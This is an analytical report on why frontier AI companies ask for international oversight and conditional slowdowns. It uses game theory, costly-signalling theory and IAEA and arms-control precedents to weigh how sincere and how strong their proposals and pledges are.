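# AI developers' calls for international oversight as a way to make their own restraint viable

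## Why a company says it cannot slow down alone

Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have asked for international oversight of advanced AI, in some cases by an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. They have also said they would slow down if their rivals did. The three companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable AI models of their time, and they argue that a company that holds back alone loses its place to a competitor that does not.

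On 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It said its own pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it wanted shared standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind.

A company in that position might want common rules, especially international ones, because they are the only way out of a race it cannot leave on its own. Or the absence of such rules might give it an ongoing reason to stay in the race. Its public statements could be identical in both cases. To tell the two apart, one has to know when a promise to slow down requires the company to give anything up.

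### The trap as a game

In this example, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number is better for the company that gets it.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing earns A one more point whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

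In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) described the same structure in professional ice hockey. After a player suffered a serious head injury, another told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. If the league required helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind."

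A government can do for the two companies what the league could do for the players. If it fines a company two points for racing, racing alone yields 2 instead of 4, and racing together yields 0 each instead of 2. Slowing still yields 3 if the other company slows and 1 if it races, so slowing is now the better choice whatever the other company does. Both companies slow and get 3 each, and neither is fined. Any fine above one point would have the same effect. A company that is racing can therefore ask for a law against racing without contradicting itself.

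A hockey league can require helmets without worrying that a foreign league's players will go without them and win, but a government that restrains its AI companies has to worry about foreign competitors. The payoffs are the same for two states as for two companies. A state that restrains its companies gets 1 if the other state lets its companies race, while a state that lets its companies race gets 4 if the other holds back and 2 if it doesn't. The government therefore declines to legislate for the same reason each company declined to slow down. A domestic rule also fails to secure the payoff of 3 for each home company if a foreign developer is racing, because both home companies are then slowing down alone.

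In the domestic-foreign trap, companies will not slow down because their domestic rivals are racing, and their government will not make them all slow down because a foreign state is racing. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, the Homeland Security News Wire commentary *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* said that companies were reluctant because they feared losing ground to competitors, and that President Trump refused because he feared losing ground to China. Three months earlier, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) had described the incentives of commercial and national competition as "hard to escape". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, coordinate a slowdown.

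How much of this follows from the numbers? Quite a lot, and two of them deserve suspicion.

The claim that a company cannot slow down alone assumes that the benefits of slowing, such as a safer product or the trust of customers and regulators, would not outweigh its lost ground. With more than two players, it also matters how many have to join. Schelling used the letter *k* for the smallest group whose members gain from restraint even if everyone else carries on. For whaling ships, *k* may not exist, because if enough outsiders hunt without limit, no group of restrained crews will be better off, however large it is. For ships that want a lighthouse, *k* is the number needed to make each ship's share of the cost worth paying, even if others use the light for free. "We cannot slow alone" means that *k* is greater than one. "We cannot slow without China" is a much stronger claim, which requires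 separately showing that no group of developers outside China is large enough.

The 4 for racing alone is also suspicious, because someone who believes that a careless race could end in disaster should not rank winning it above a joint slowdown. If the 4 is lowered to 2.5, A prefers to slow if B slows (3 against 2.5) but still prefers to race if B races (2 against 1). A's best choice then depends on what it expects B to do, so OpenAI's complaint about not knowing its rivals' standards makes sense. The complaint would not make sense in the original game, because racing is better there whatever the rival does. A company that says it would slow if others did is therefore making a claim about its own payoffs. Either it ranks a joint slowdown above racing alone, or it expects to be held to its word.

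### What a verified treaty would change

No authority above states can levy the fine. A treaty alone does not change the payoffs, because a state that signs and then secretly races still gets its 4. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), uses a game with this structure to illustrate the need for promises. Whoever holds back first gives the other a reason to cheat, so the players reach the better outcome only if they trust each other or can make enforceable promises.

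Verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement, supplies some of that enforcement. Suppose the points are earned yearly, both states care about the next ten years, and a state that discovers cheating goes back to racing. Keeping the treaty earns 3 points a year, or 30 in total. A state that cheats unnoticed for one year earns 4 points that year and 2 in each of the other nine, or 22 in total. Five unnoticed years would earn it 30, so cheating earns more than keeping the treaty only if it stays hidden for longer than that. Early detection also protects the honest state, which earns 19 points if it is cheated for one year, one fewer than if it had raced from the start.

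On these figures, inspection can be imperfect as long as it is quick compared with the period that matters. This no longer holds if a lead never closes, because the cheat then keeps its 4 permanently. Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems that do AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. If they are right, a year's head start could grow instead of shrinking, and inspectors would have far less time to find a breach.

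The parties would also have to agree on what to inspect. Schelling observed that parties often cannot see the conduct they are bargaining over, so they have to base the bargain on something they can see. An employer, for example, cannot measure a salesman's effort, so he pays a commission on sales. For AI, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which are physical and hard to hide at scale. In November 2026 the company favoured perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, used together with other evaluations. Neither approach directly measures how dangerous the systems are, which is what a treaty would really be about.

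Schelling described another way for parties that do not trust each other to cooperate. Suppose two people each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does too. Each may be tempted to cheat if the other pays first, and the suspicion alone can stop the deal. If they instead take turns making many small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time, and each has a reason to keep paying so that the other will continue. A slowdown can in principle work the same way, in short steps that each side checks before taking another.

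### Governments at two tables

This report has so far treated each state as a single player with one set of payoffs, but governments also have to win support for an agreement at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, by the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader negotiates with foreign counterparts and also with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home, and needs terms that both sides will accept.

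Putnam's central concept is the win-set, which is the set of all international agreements that would gain enough support at home in a yes-or-no vote of constituents. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Putnam defines ratification broadly, to include both a US Senate vote and any informal process a government needs to carry out a bargain. Ratification fails, for example, when trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with its creditors.

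Frontier developers have something like a vote on any agreement to limit AI training, because it would depend on their data centres, records and engineers, and because they lobby the legislators who would have to approve it. Their actions at home enlarge or shrink their government's win-set, the range of international agreements it could get approved domestically. A company that calls for a treaty abroad but fights binding rules at home makes the treaty less likely, even if its leaders want one.

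A small win-set can help a negotiator, because a plausible claim that his legislature would reject a concession makes him harder to push around. Putnam quotes a British diplomat for whom lamenting one's domestic constraints is "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation." This should make an outsider wary of anyone in the trap who claims to be constrained, since the constraint may be real but is also convenient. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, where a party breaks a deal because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, where it cannot deliver because its own side will not ratify. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, and a party that has changed its mind has good reason to blame its own side.

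Putnam's main example supports the sincere reading. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of one per cent of national product, Japan to new efforts to reach seven per cent growth, and the United States to lift controls on domestic oil prices. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt resisted the stimulus in public to the end, though he privately favoured it. He could not get it past his finance ministry, his coalition partner and the central bank, and "let himself be pushed". American negotiators invited foreign governments to press Washington harder on oil imports. On Putnam's account, the governments kept nearly every pledge, and probably none of them would have adopted the same policies on the same scale without the summit.

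People sometimes ask for outside pressure when they want a policy but cannot get it adopted at home. AI company leaders who wanted to slow down but could not because of their investors and rivals might well do as Schmidt did. Bonn is only one case, however, and Putnam concedes that it is hard to establish what would have happened without the summit. He also found that foreign pressure worked only because a strong faction inside each government already wanted the policy. A treaty on AI would need such a faction in both the US and Chinese governments.

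### Promises that cost something

A company could show that it means what it says by binding itself, if Schelling is right that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the man merely announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, then paying more would leave him worse off than not buying, and the seller can see that.

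Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. The right is useful because a borrower whom nobody can sue cannot make a believable promise to repay. By the same reasoning, an AI company that wanted rivals and governments to rely on its word would seek liability, for example through a contract or a statute with penalties that its own board could not waive.

Political scientists later sorted such signals by when the sender incurs a loss. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by creating a penalty for failing to follow through later, such as voters' anger at a broken public commitment. He sinks costs by spending up front, as when he mobilises troops. Both are costly signals, which show intent because someone without that intent would not send them. A statement that exposes the speaker to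 no loss is cheap talk, though it can still be sincere.

A single signal can combine sunk costs and tied hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops costs money now and also improves the odds in a war, and in his model a leader who signals this way may be bluffing. In experiments by Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sunk costs and tied hands made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but low-cost versions did no better than free ones. Of the four mechanisms, only an up-front cost that the sender could recover by keeping its word raised credibility even when it was small. A company could imitate this by placing a large deposit with an outside body and getting the money back when it slowed down.

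A public promise to slow down if others do looks like hand-tying. Quek, following Fearon, notes a weakness in all such signals: the sender loses nothing if the situation they cover never arises. Here, that situation is rivals slowing down.

Let *p* be the chance that the rivals meet the condition, and *c* what slowing down would then cost the company. The expected cost of the pledge is *p* × *c*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that *c* is $10 billion and the pledge brings $0.5 billion in goodwill from the public, employees and regulators. The last column is for a firm that sees no value in slowing down and has to keep its word if the rivals meet the condition.

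| Chance that rivals slow (*p*) | Expected cost (*p* × *c*) | Gain in reputation | Net result for the insincere firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2bn | $0.5bn | +$0.3bn |
| 5% | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | 0 |
| 60% | $6bn | $0.5bn | −$5.5bn |

If the chance of a general slowdown, *p*, is 2 per cent, the insincere firm pledges, and so does everybody else, so an outsider learns nothing from the pledge. At 60 per cent it stays silent. A sincere firm, by contrast, values the dangers avoided by a joint slowdown at $12 billion. It gains the goodwill whether or not the condition is met, and a further $2 billion if it is, so it pledges at every value of *p*. With these numbers, a pledge distinguishes the sincere firm from the insincere one only when the chance of a general slowdown is above one in twenty.

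The table makes the pledge look more informative than it is, because it assumes that the insincere firm would pay the $10 billion when the time came. If nothing binds the firm, it will compare that sum with the cost of breaking its word. Suppose breaking it would cost half a billion dollars in lost goodwill. Even at *p* = 60 per cent, the pledge then has an expected cost of $0.3 billion, which is still less than it brings in. A condition that is likely to be met therefore makes a pledge informative only if breaking the pledge would cost the firm a lot.

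Vague wording makes a pledge less credible. Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room as possible for discretion, because the other side will see the loophole. He cited a 1950 American plan to give more aid to Marshall Plan countries that followed sound policies. The plan lacked credibility because nobody had settled how much each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had been rewarded. A pledge to slow down "if others do" can have the same problem when it does not specify who the others are, how much slowing is required, or who will judge.

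Conditional pledges can also cancel one another out. If company A promises to slow down once company B does, and B promises to slow down once A does, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises, because neither condition has been met. An observer who checks only whether the companies kept their promises will find no violations.

A company can also reserve the right to weaken its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, OpenAI's revised safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. This provision rests on the same claim about competition as a pledge to strengthen safeguards if rivals do, but only the provision takes effect while companies are still racing.

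### What to look for

Since the wording of a company's call settles so little, a more useful test of its sincerity is whether it acts to raise *p*. In the example above, each additional percentage point costs the insincere firm an expected $100 million, provided it would have to keep its word, and is worth $20 million to the sincere firm. The insincere firm therefore hopes the agreement it calls for never arrives, while the sincere firm has reason to spend money on bringing it about. A company could act to raise *p* by stating its condition precisely enough for an outsider to judge, opening itself to inspection before anyone requires it, or backing binding rules at home that enlarge its government's win-set. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, which would be evidence of sincerity if its lobbying matches the announcement.

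This evidence can mislead, because a firm may want rules that would burden smaller competitors more than itself. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape rules to serve their own interests. Such a firm would work hard to raise *p* without caring about restraint. Readers can guard against this mistake by asking whether the rule the firm supports would have stopped or delayed anything it planned to do.

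Racing while waiting for a joint slowdown is weak evidence about a company's sincerity. Even if a joint slowdown is the best outcome for everyone, a sincere company races as long as it expects its rivals to. Sacrifices it makes without waiting for them are better evidence. Examples include OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in starting to train its next model, which Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* mentions. These are sunk costs in Fearon's sense, and their weight as evidence depends on how much of its competitive position the company actually gave up and whether it would have had to stop anyway to repair its own security.

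## The proposals for an international AI agency

The bodies that AI leaders have proposed range from one that would set technical standards, which governments could ignore, to an inspectorate that could restrict a company's products.

### What each proposal would allow

The earliest proposal called for the most powerful of these bodies. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, their term for AI far more capable than a roughly human-level system. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. OpenAI said the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely companies deployed their systems, and set security requirements.

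The three men also suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability, which the leading developers would agree on and the new organisation would back. Such a limit would hold back even a company whose models had passed every test. They gave no threshold, growth rate or penalty. In their suggested order, companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries would then put it into effect.

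Altman returned to the comparison at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, and that it should be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances (Japan Today, 2026). In May Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the United States should lead the body and China should belong to it. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he suggested building it by linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other countries were setting up. Such institutes test models but generally cannot order a company to do anything.

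On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki proposed an organisation that would let the world act together, if necessary by slowing frontier development. They did not say who would decide that a slowdown was needed or whether a company could refuse one. In the same document, they listed an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals and said AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They justified this goal by saying that researchers will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment, the work of getting AI to act as people intend. OpenAI would therefore be speeding up AI research before the proposed organisation existed.

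Three weeks later Altman offered countries and companies a reason to join. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarises his *Financial Times* op-ed, which proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to participants who "follow the rules". Presumably rule-breakers would lose access, which is the closest OpenAI has come to proposing an international penalty. Losing access would hurt a country that buys its AI from American companies, but it would matter much less to China, which has its own frontier developers, or to OpenAI, which would be one of the suppliers.

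In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called on the United States to create a national standards body for AI, which he hoped other countries would build international standards on. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. Developers would at first share frontier models with it voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release", wording that would allow a company to hand over a model only a week before launch. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The rule could cover foreign models and open ones, which anyone can download. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis had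 briefed the Trump administration, rival companies and European officials beforehand, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and wanted the body running by the end of the year. The same article reported that Amodei preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

Exclusion from the US market is the clearest sanction in any of these proposals, but it applies only when a company releases a model. A developer whose model failed the test could still use it internally, including to build the next one. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the blogger thezvi quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. The objection overlooks the market ban and the possible slowdown, but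 it is fair about internal use.

OpenAI took up international rules again on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which asked the United States to lead work on shared technical standards. The standards would cover capability measurement, incident reporting and human oversight of automated research. They would also track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reported that the standards would not automatically create licensing, mandatory pre-release reviews or approval requirements. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) stated more firmly that OpenAI did not intend the framework as a system for any of these, and added that each government would decide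 whether and how to write the standards into law.

OpenAI also explained what it meant by "pacing", the companies' word for slowing AI's growth so that safety work can keep up. In a passage quoted by The Standard, it wrote that pacing "is not about maintaining a predetermined speed" but about keeping alignment research ahead of capabilities. This differs from the yearly limit proposed in 2023, which would have set a speed in advance.

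Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council two days later. Altman asked for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, along with rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He argued that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He also said that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again.

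A rule against training such models would be very strict, and somebody would have to judge whether a company's case was strong enough. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Altman told the Council that governments could decide how to bring the standards into their legal systems. He did not give the job of judging to an international body, so a company would judge its own case if its government did nothing.

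Amodei, speaking by video, called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The weapons ban is the only outright prohibition he asked for, and it would restrict how people use AI rather than how capable it becomes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states from developing such weapons by any means, but it has no inspectorate. The Journal reported that Amodei promised Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe. But he described the risks as "bigger than any one company", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

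On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, OpenAI wanted the test to be whether people could still monitor the models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal did not specify where the first limit would lie, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

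| Proposal | Whom it binds | Trigger | Powers to inspect, restrict or stop | Penalty | What companies do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Any project above a threshold | Capability or computing power, level not given | Inspect, audit, test, restrict deployment; possible yearly limit on growth | None named | Adopt parts of the regime voluntarily |
| Altman in New Delhi, February 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | International coordination and rapid response | None named | Not specified |
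| Altman and Pachocki, 8 June 2026 | Leading AI efforts | "When needed" | Coordinate a slowdown | None named | OpenAI builds an automated AI researcher |
| Altman's op-ed, July 2026 | Countries and companies that join | Joining the forum | Set standards, analyse risks | Loss of access, by implication | Not specified |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Benchmark scores, then release | Test models; later block US deployment; coordinate a slowdown | Exclusion from the US market, once tests are mandatory | Share models voluntarily before release |
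| OpenAI, 21 September 2026 | Developers in countries that adopt the standards | Measures of self-improvement, incidents | Common measurement, oversight rules and reporting; no licensing | Left to governments | Avoid fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe |
| Altman at the UN, 23 September 2026 | As above | As above | Common tests, verification of compliance, incident reporting | Left to governments | OpenAI slows down alone when it judges this necessary |
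| Amodei at the UN, 23 September 2026 | Parties to the agreements | Weapons use, serious incidents | Ban on AI-made biological weapons, common tests, verification | None named | Anthropic slows down as much as safety requires |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | Every frontier developer | Capability thresholds, the first not set | Proof of safeguards before each threshold, with no checker named | None named | OpenAI publishes a measure of its progress |

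### Whether the powers shrank

Over these three and a half years, OpenAI's stated aims became more ambitious while the powers it requested became weaker. In 2023 it suggested a limit on how fast AI improves, and by November 2026 it wanted a limit on how far AI may surpass people. Altman and Lehane kept invoking the IAEA, but after 2023 OpenAI did not again spell out an international power to inspect a company or restrict its products. The nearest it came was Altman's request for standards that would let countries verify compliance.

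The change is clearest on licensing. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to exempt developers below the threshold from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", which implies that developers above it would face them. The September 2026 standards were for the frontier, but OpenAI said they would not amount to licensing.

However, OpenAI's 2023 text described a final arrangement that it expected the world to need "eventually", and a company gives up nothing by asking for a strong agency at an unspecified date. Its September 2026 text described work that governments could begin at once. The 2023 plan also put voluntary steps and national action before the agency, so the later standards could be an early stage of the same plan. Yet OpenAI now believes that the systems the agency was meant for are much closer. If it still wanted the agency, it would probably have described it more exactly by now.

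OpenAI may have asked for strong powers when nobody was likely to grant them and for weaker ones once somebody might, but there is good evidence against a simple version of this explanation. On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory safety regulation based on capability. He also called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". A company steadily backing away from binding rules would have had little reason to publish that, unless it expected Congress not to act.

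The other explanation is that OpenAI adjusted its proposals to a hostile White House. Claims Journal reported in May that officials had already indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. An agency the United States refused to join would have no authority over most frontier developers. A company that wanted something achievable might therefore drop the inspectorate, put Washington in charge and present the plan as American leadership. OpenAI's September post fits this description well. In it, the company warned that without US leadership a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" could take hold.

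The White House's hostility alone does not explain why the September proposal was weaker, because the White House was already hostile in May and June, when OpenAI proposed both a body that would include China and an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. The administration was also more open to reviewing models before release than to a global agency. In June it froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government. OpenAI released the model publicly only after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, Axios reported. Hassabis then proposed a test that could become mandatory, and described the administration's response as "very positive". OpenAI could therefore apparently have got a hearing in Washington without disclaiming mandatory reviews.

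When the developer addressed other developers on 30 November, it could have proposed a first limit and an outside checker without anyone's permission, and invited its rivals to accept them. It may have left both open so that the rivals could help choose them, which would be a sensible way to start a negotiation. But until someone chooses a limit and a checker, no outsider can say whether a company has exceeded the limit.

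Adjustment to the White House explains the move from an international authority to US-led standards. It explains the disclaimer about licensing and the missing details in November much less well. Those are more likely signs that the proposals were weakened.

### How the IAEA works

The IAEA does two different things, so a company that asks for "something like the IAEA" could mean either. The agency publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, which are mostly advisory. It also carries out inspections, called safeguards, to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 resembled the inspectorate, while its September 2026 standards are closer to the advisory work.

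The IAEA's founding statute, which came into force in 1957, gave the agency the task of spreading peaceful nuclear technology while making sure that its help did not serve military ends. Inspectors could track the material and equipment the agency supplied, and anything else a state chose to place under safeguards. A state that took no supplies from the agency and placed nothing under safeguards could build reactors or bombs without being inspected.

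The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made inspection a duty for most of its members. Five countries had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty let them keep their weapons in exchange for a promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, the treaty recognised these members' right to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

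The inspectors' basic method is bookkeeping. A state declares how much nuclear material each facility holds and reports what enters and leaves. The operator periodically measures the stock, and the inspectors check the figures and calculate how much is missing:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and ends it with 107. Three kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA assumes that a state could make a bomb from about 8 kilograms, so the gap is worrying but smaller than one weapon's worth.

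Measurement errors make diversion harder to detect at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could hide the loss of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also relies on seals, cameras and visits at short notice. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn either into a weapon within weeks.

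Inspectors who check a state's records can verify only the material it has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA had been inspecting for years. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. A state that accepts the protocol reports on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuge parts. It also admits inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and lets them take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared material. The protocol is voluntary, and some states have not accepted it.

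The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance from a state that breaks the rules and suspend the state's membership rights. For anything harsher, its 35-member board reports the violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, ten months after the board reported it, but took no action when the board reported Syria in 2011. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the same five countries to keep nuclear weapons. If an AI agency also referred violations to the Council, the United States and China would each have a veto, and they are the two countries whose developers the agency would most need to restrain.

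### Where the comparison strains

Most IAEA inspections take place in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily open some civilian sites to inspectors, but the agency does not limit their arsenals. According to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Altman told the Security Council that competing countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology". The IAEA is an example, but the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads while it was operating. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect everyone else while the leading American and Chinese developers continued to race.

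The AI proposals from OpenAI and Hassabis would restrain the leading developers. OpenAI's 2023 threshold would cover the largest projects and exempt small ones, and Hassabis would exempt any model not at the frontier.

An AI inspector's task would also differ from a nuclear inspector's. A non-nuclear state has promised not to divert any material to weapons, so the nuclear inspector is looking for something forbidden. Every developer is free to train a more capable model, and the AI inspector would have to judge when doing so had become too dangerous. The agency would need an agreed threshold before it could find anyone in violation, but OpenAI's November proposal does not specify a first limit.

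American and Soviet arms control tried to restrain the leading powers. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two countries agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and they sent inspectors to each other's sites without involving an international agency. The United States and China could limit AI training in the same way if both were willing to accept limits and let the other check compliance.

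The Baruch Plan of 1946 is an even closer precedent, because it would have placed the leading country's own nuclear programme under international control. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that June, when only the United States had the bomb. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

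The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks before setting up controls, and he refused to give up the veto. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Historians disagree about whether Baruch's offer was sincere. The United States made it while holding a monopoly, on terms that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept. The United States also kept making bombs during the talks and tested two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. If the Soviet Union refused, it would be blamed for the failure and the United States would keep its lead. That does not show that the offer was insincere, because a government that truly wanted international control would also have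 been reluctant to disarm before the controls worked.

A US-led forum for AI would raise the same question of who gives something up first. China would have to accept rules drawn up under American leadership, and perhaps inspections, while American developers were still ahead. It would also have more to give up than the Soviet Union did in 1946, since it already has capable developers. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis can commit only their own companies, whereas Baruch spoke for the government that owned the bombs.

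## The promises to slow down if others do

Besides asking for international rules, leaders of the three companies have talked about what they would do if others held back. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, and Anthropic set out its own conditions in 2026. Each company wrote its own terms and can withdraw them without asking anyone. The statements differ in what would trigger them and in how much the company would then have to do.

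### A promise to help the leader

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a small non-profit laboratory. In it, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

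The commitment in OpenAI's Charter goes further than a slowdown, because OpenAI would stop competing while the leader carried on. The leader would then have one fewer competitor and less reason to hurry. The Charter sets no end date for this arrangement. It also doesn't say who decides whether the conditions are met, so the decision falls to OpenAI, which could keep competing unless it concluded that a rival was ahead, had a better-than-even chance of success, and was safety-conscious.

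Anthropic may already have met the trigger's forecast condition. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI better than humans at everything might be one to two years away, "maybe a little longer". If he was right about his own company, then Anthropic, which most people would call safety-conscious, was close to the odds the Charter sets. But OpenAI could reply that it expected to get there just as soon, in which case it would have no obligation to Anthropic. The clause therefore never applies when two companies are equally close, although that is when they are most tempted to cut corners.

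OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, listed the clause alongside a cap on shareholders' returns as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles* and left out the clause. Desmarais (2026) noted the omission at once in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could mean stopping for a while, but he did not say what would trigger this, and he did not promise to stop competing.

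Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, but he did not mention the old clause or explain why he had left it out. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June. OpenAI therefore had two public statements of principle, and only the older one required it to stop competing under certain conditions.

### Slowing down if everyone does

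Hassabis and Amodei discussed slowing down at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. According to the Forum's speech-recognition transcript, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting", so that society could get the transition right, and added that this would require some coordination. Amodei answered that he preferred Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years to his own. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* quotes him more fully, as saying that a slower pace "would be better for the world".

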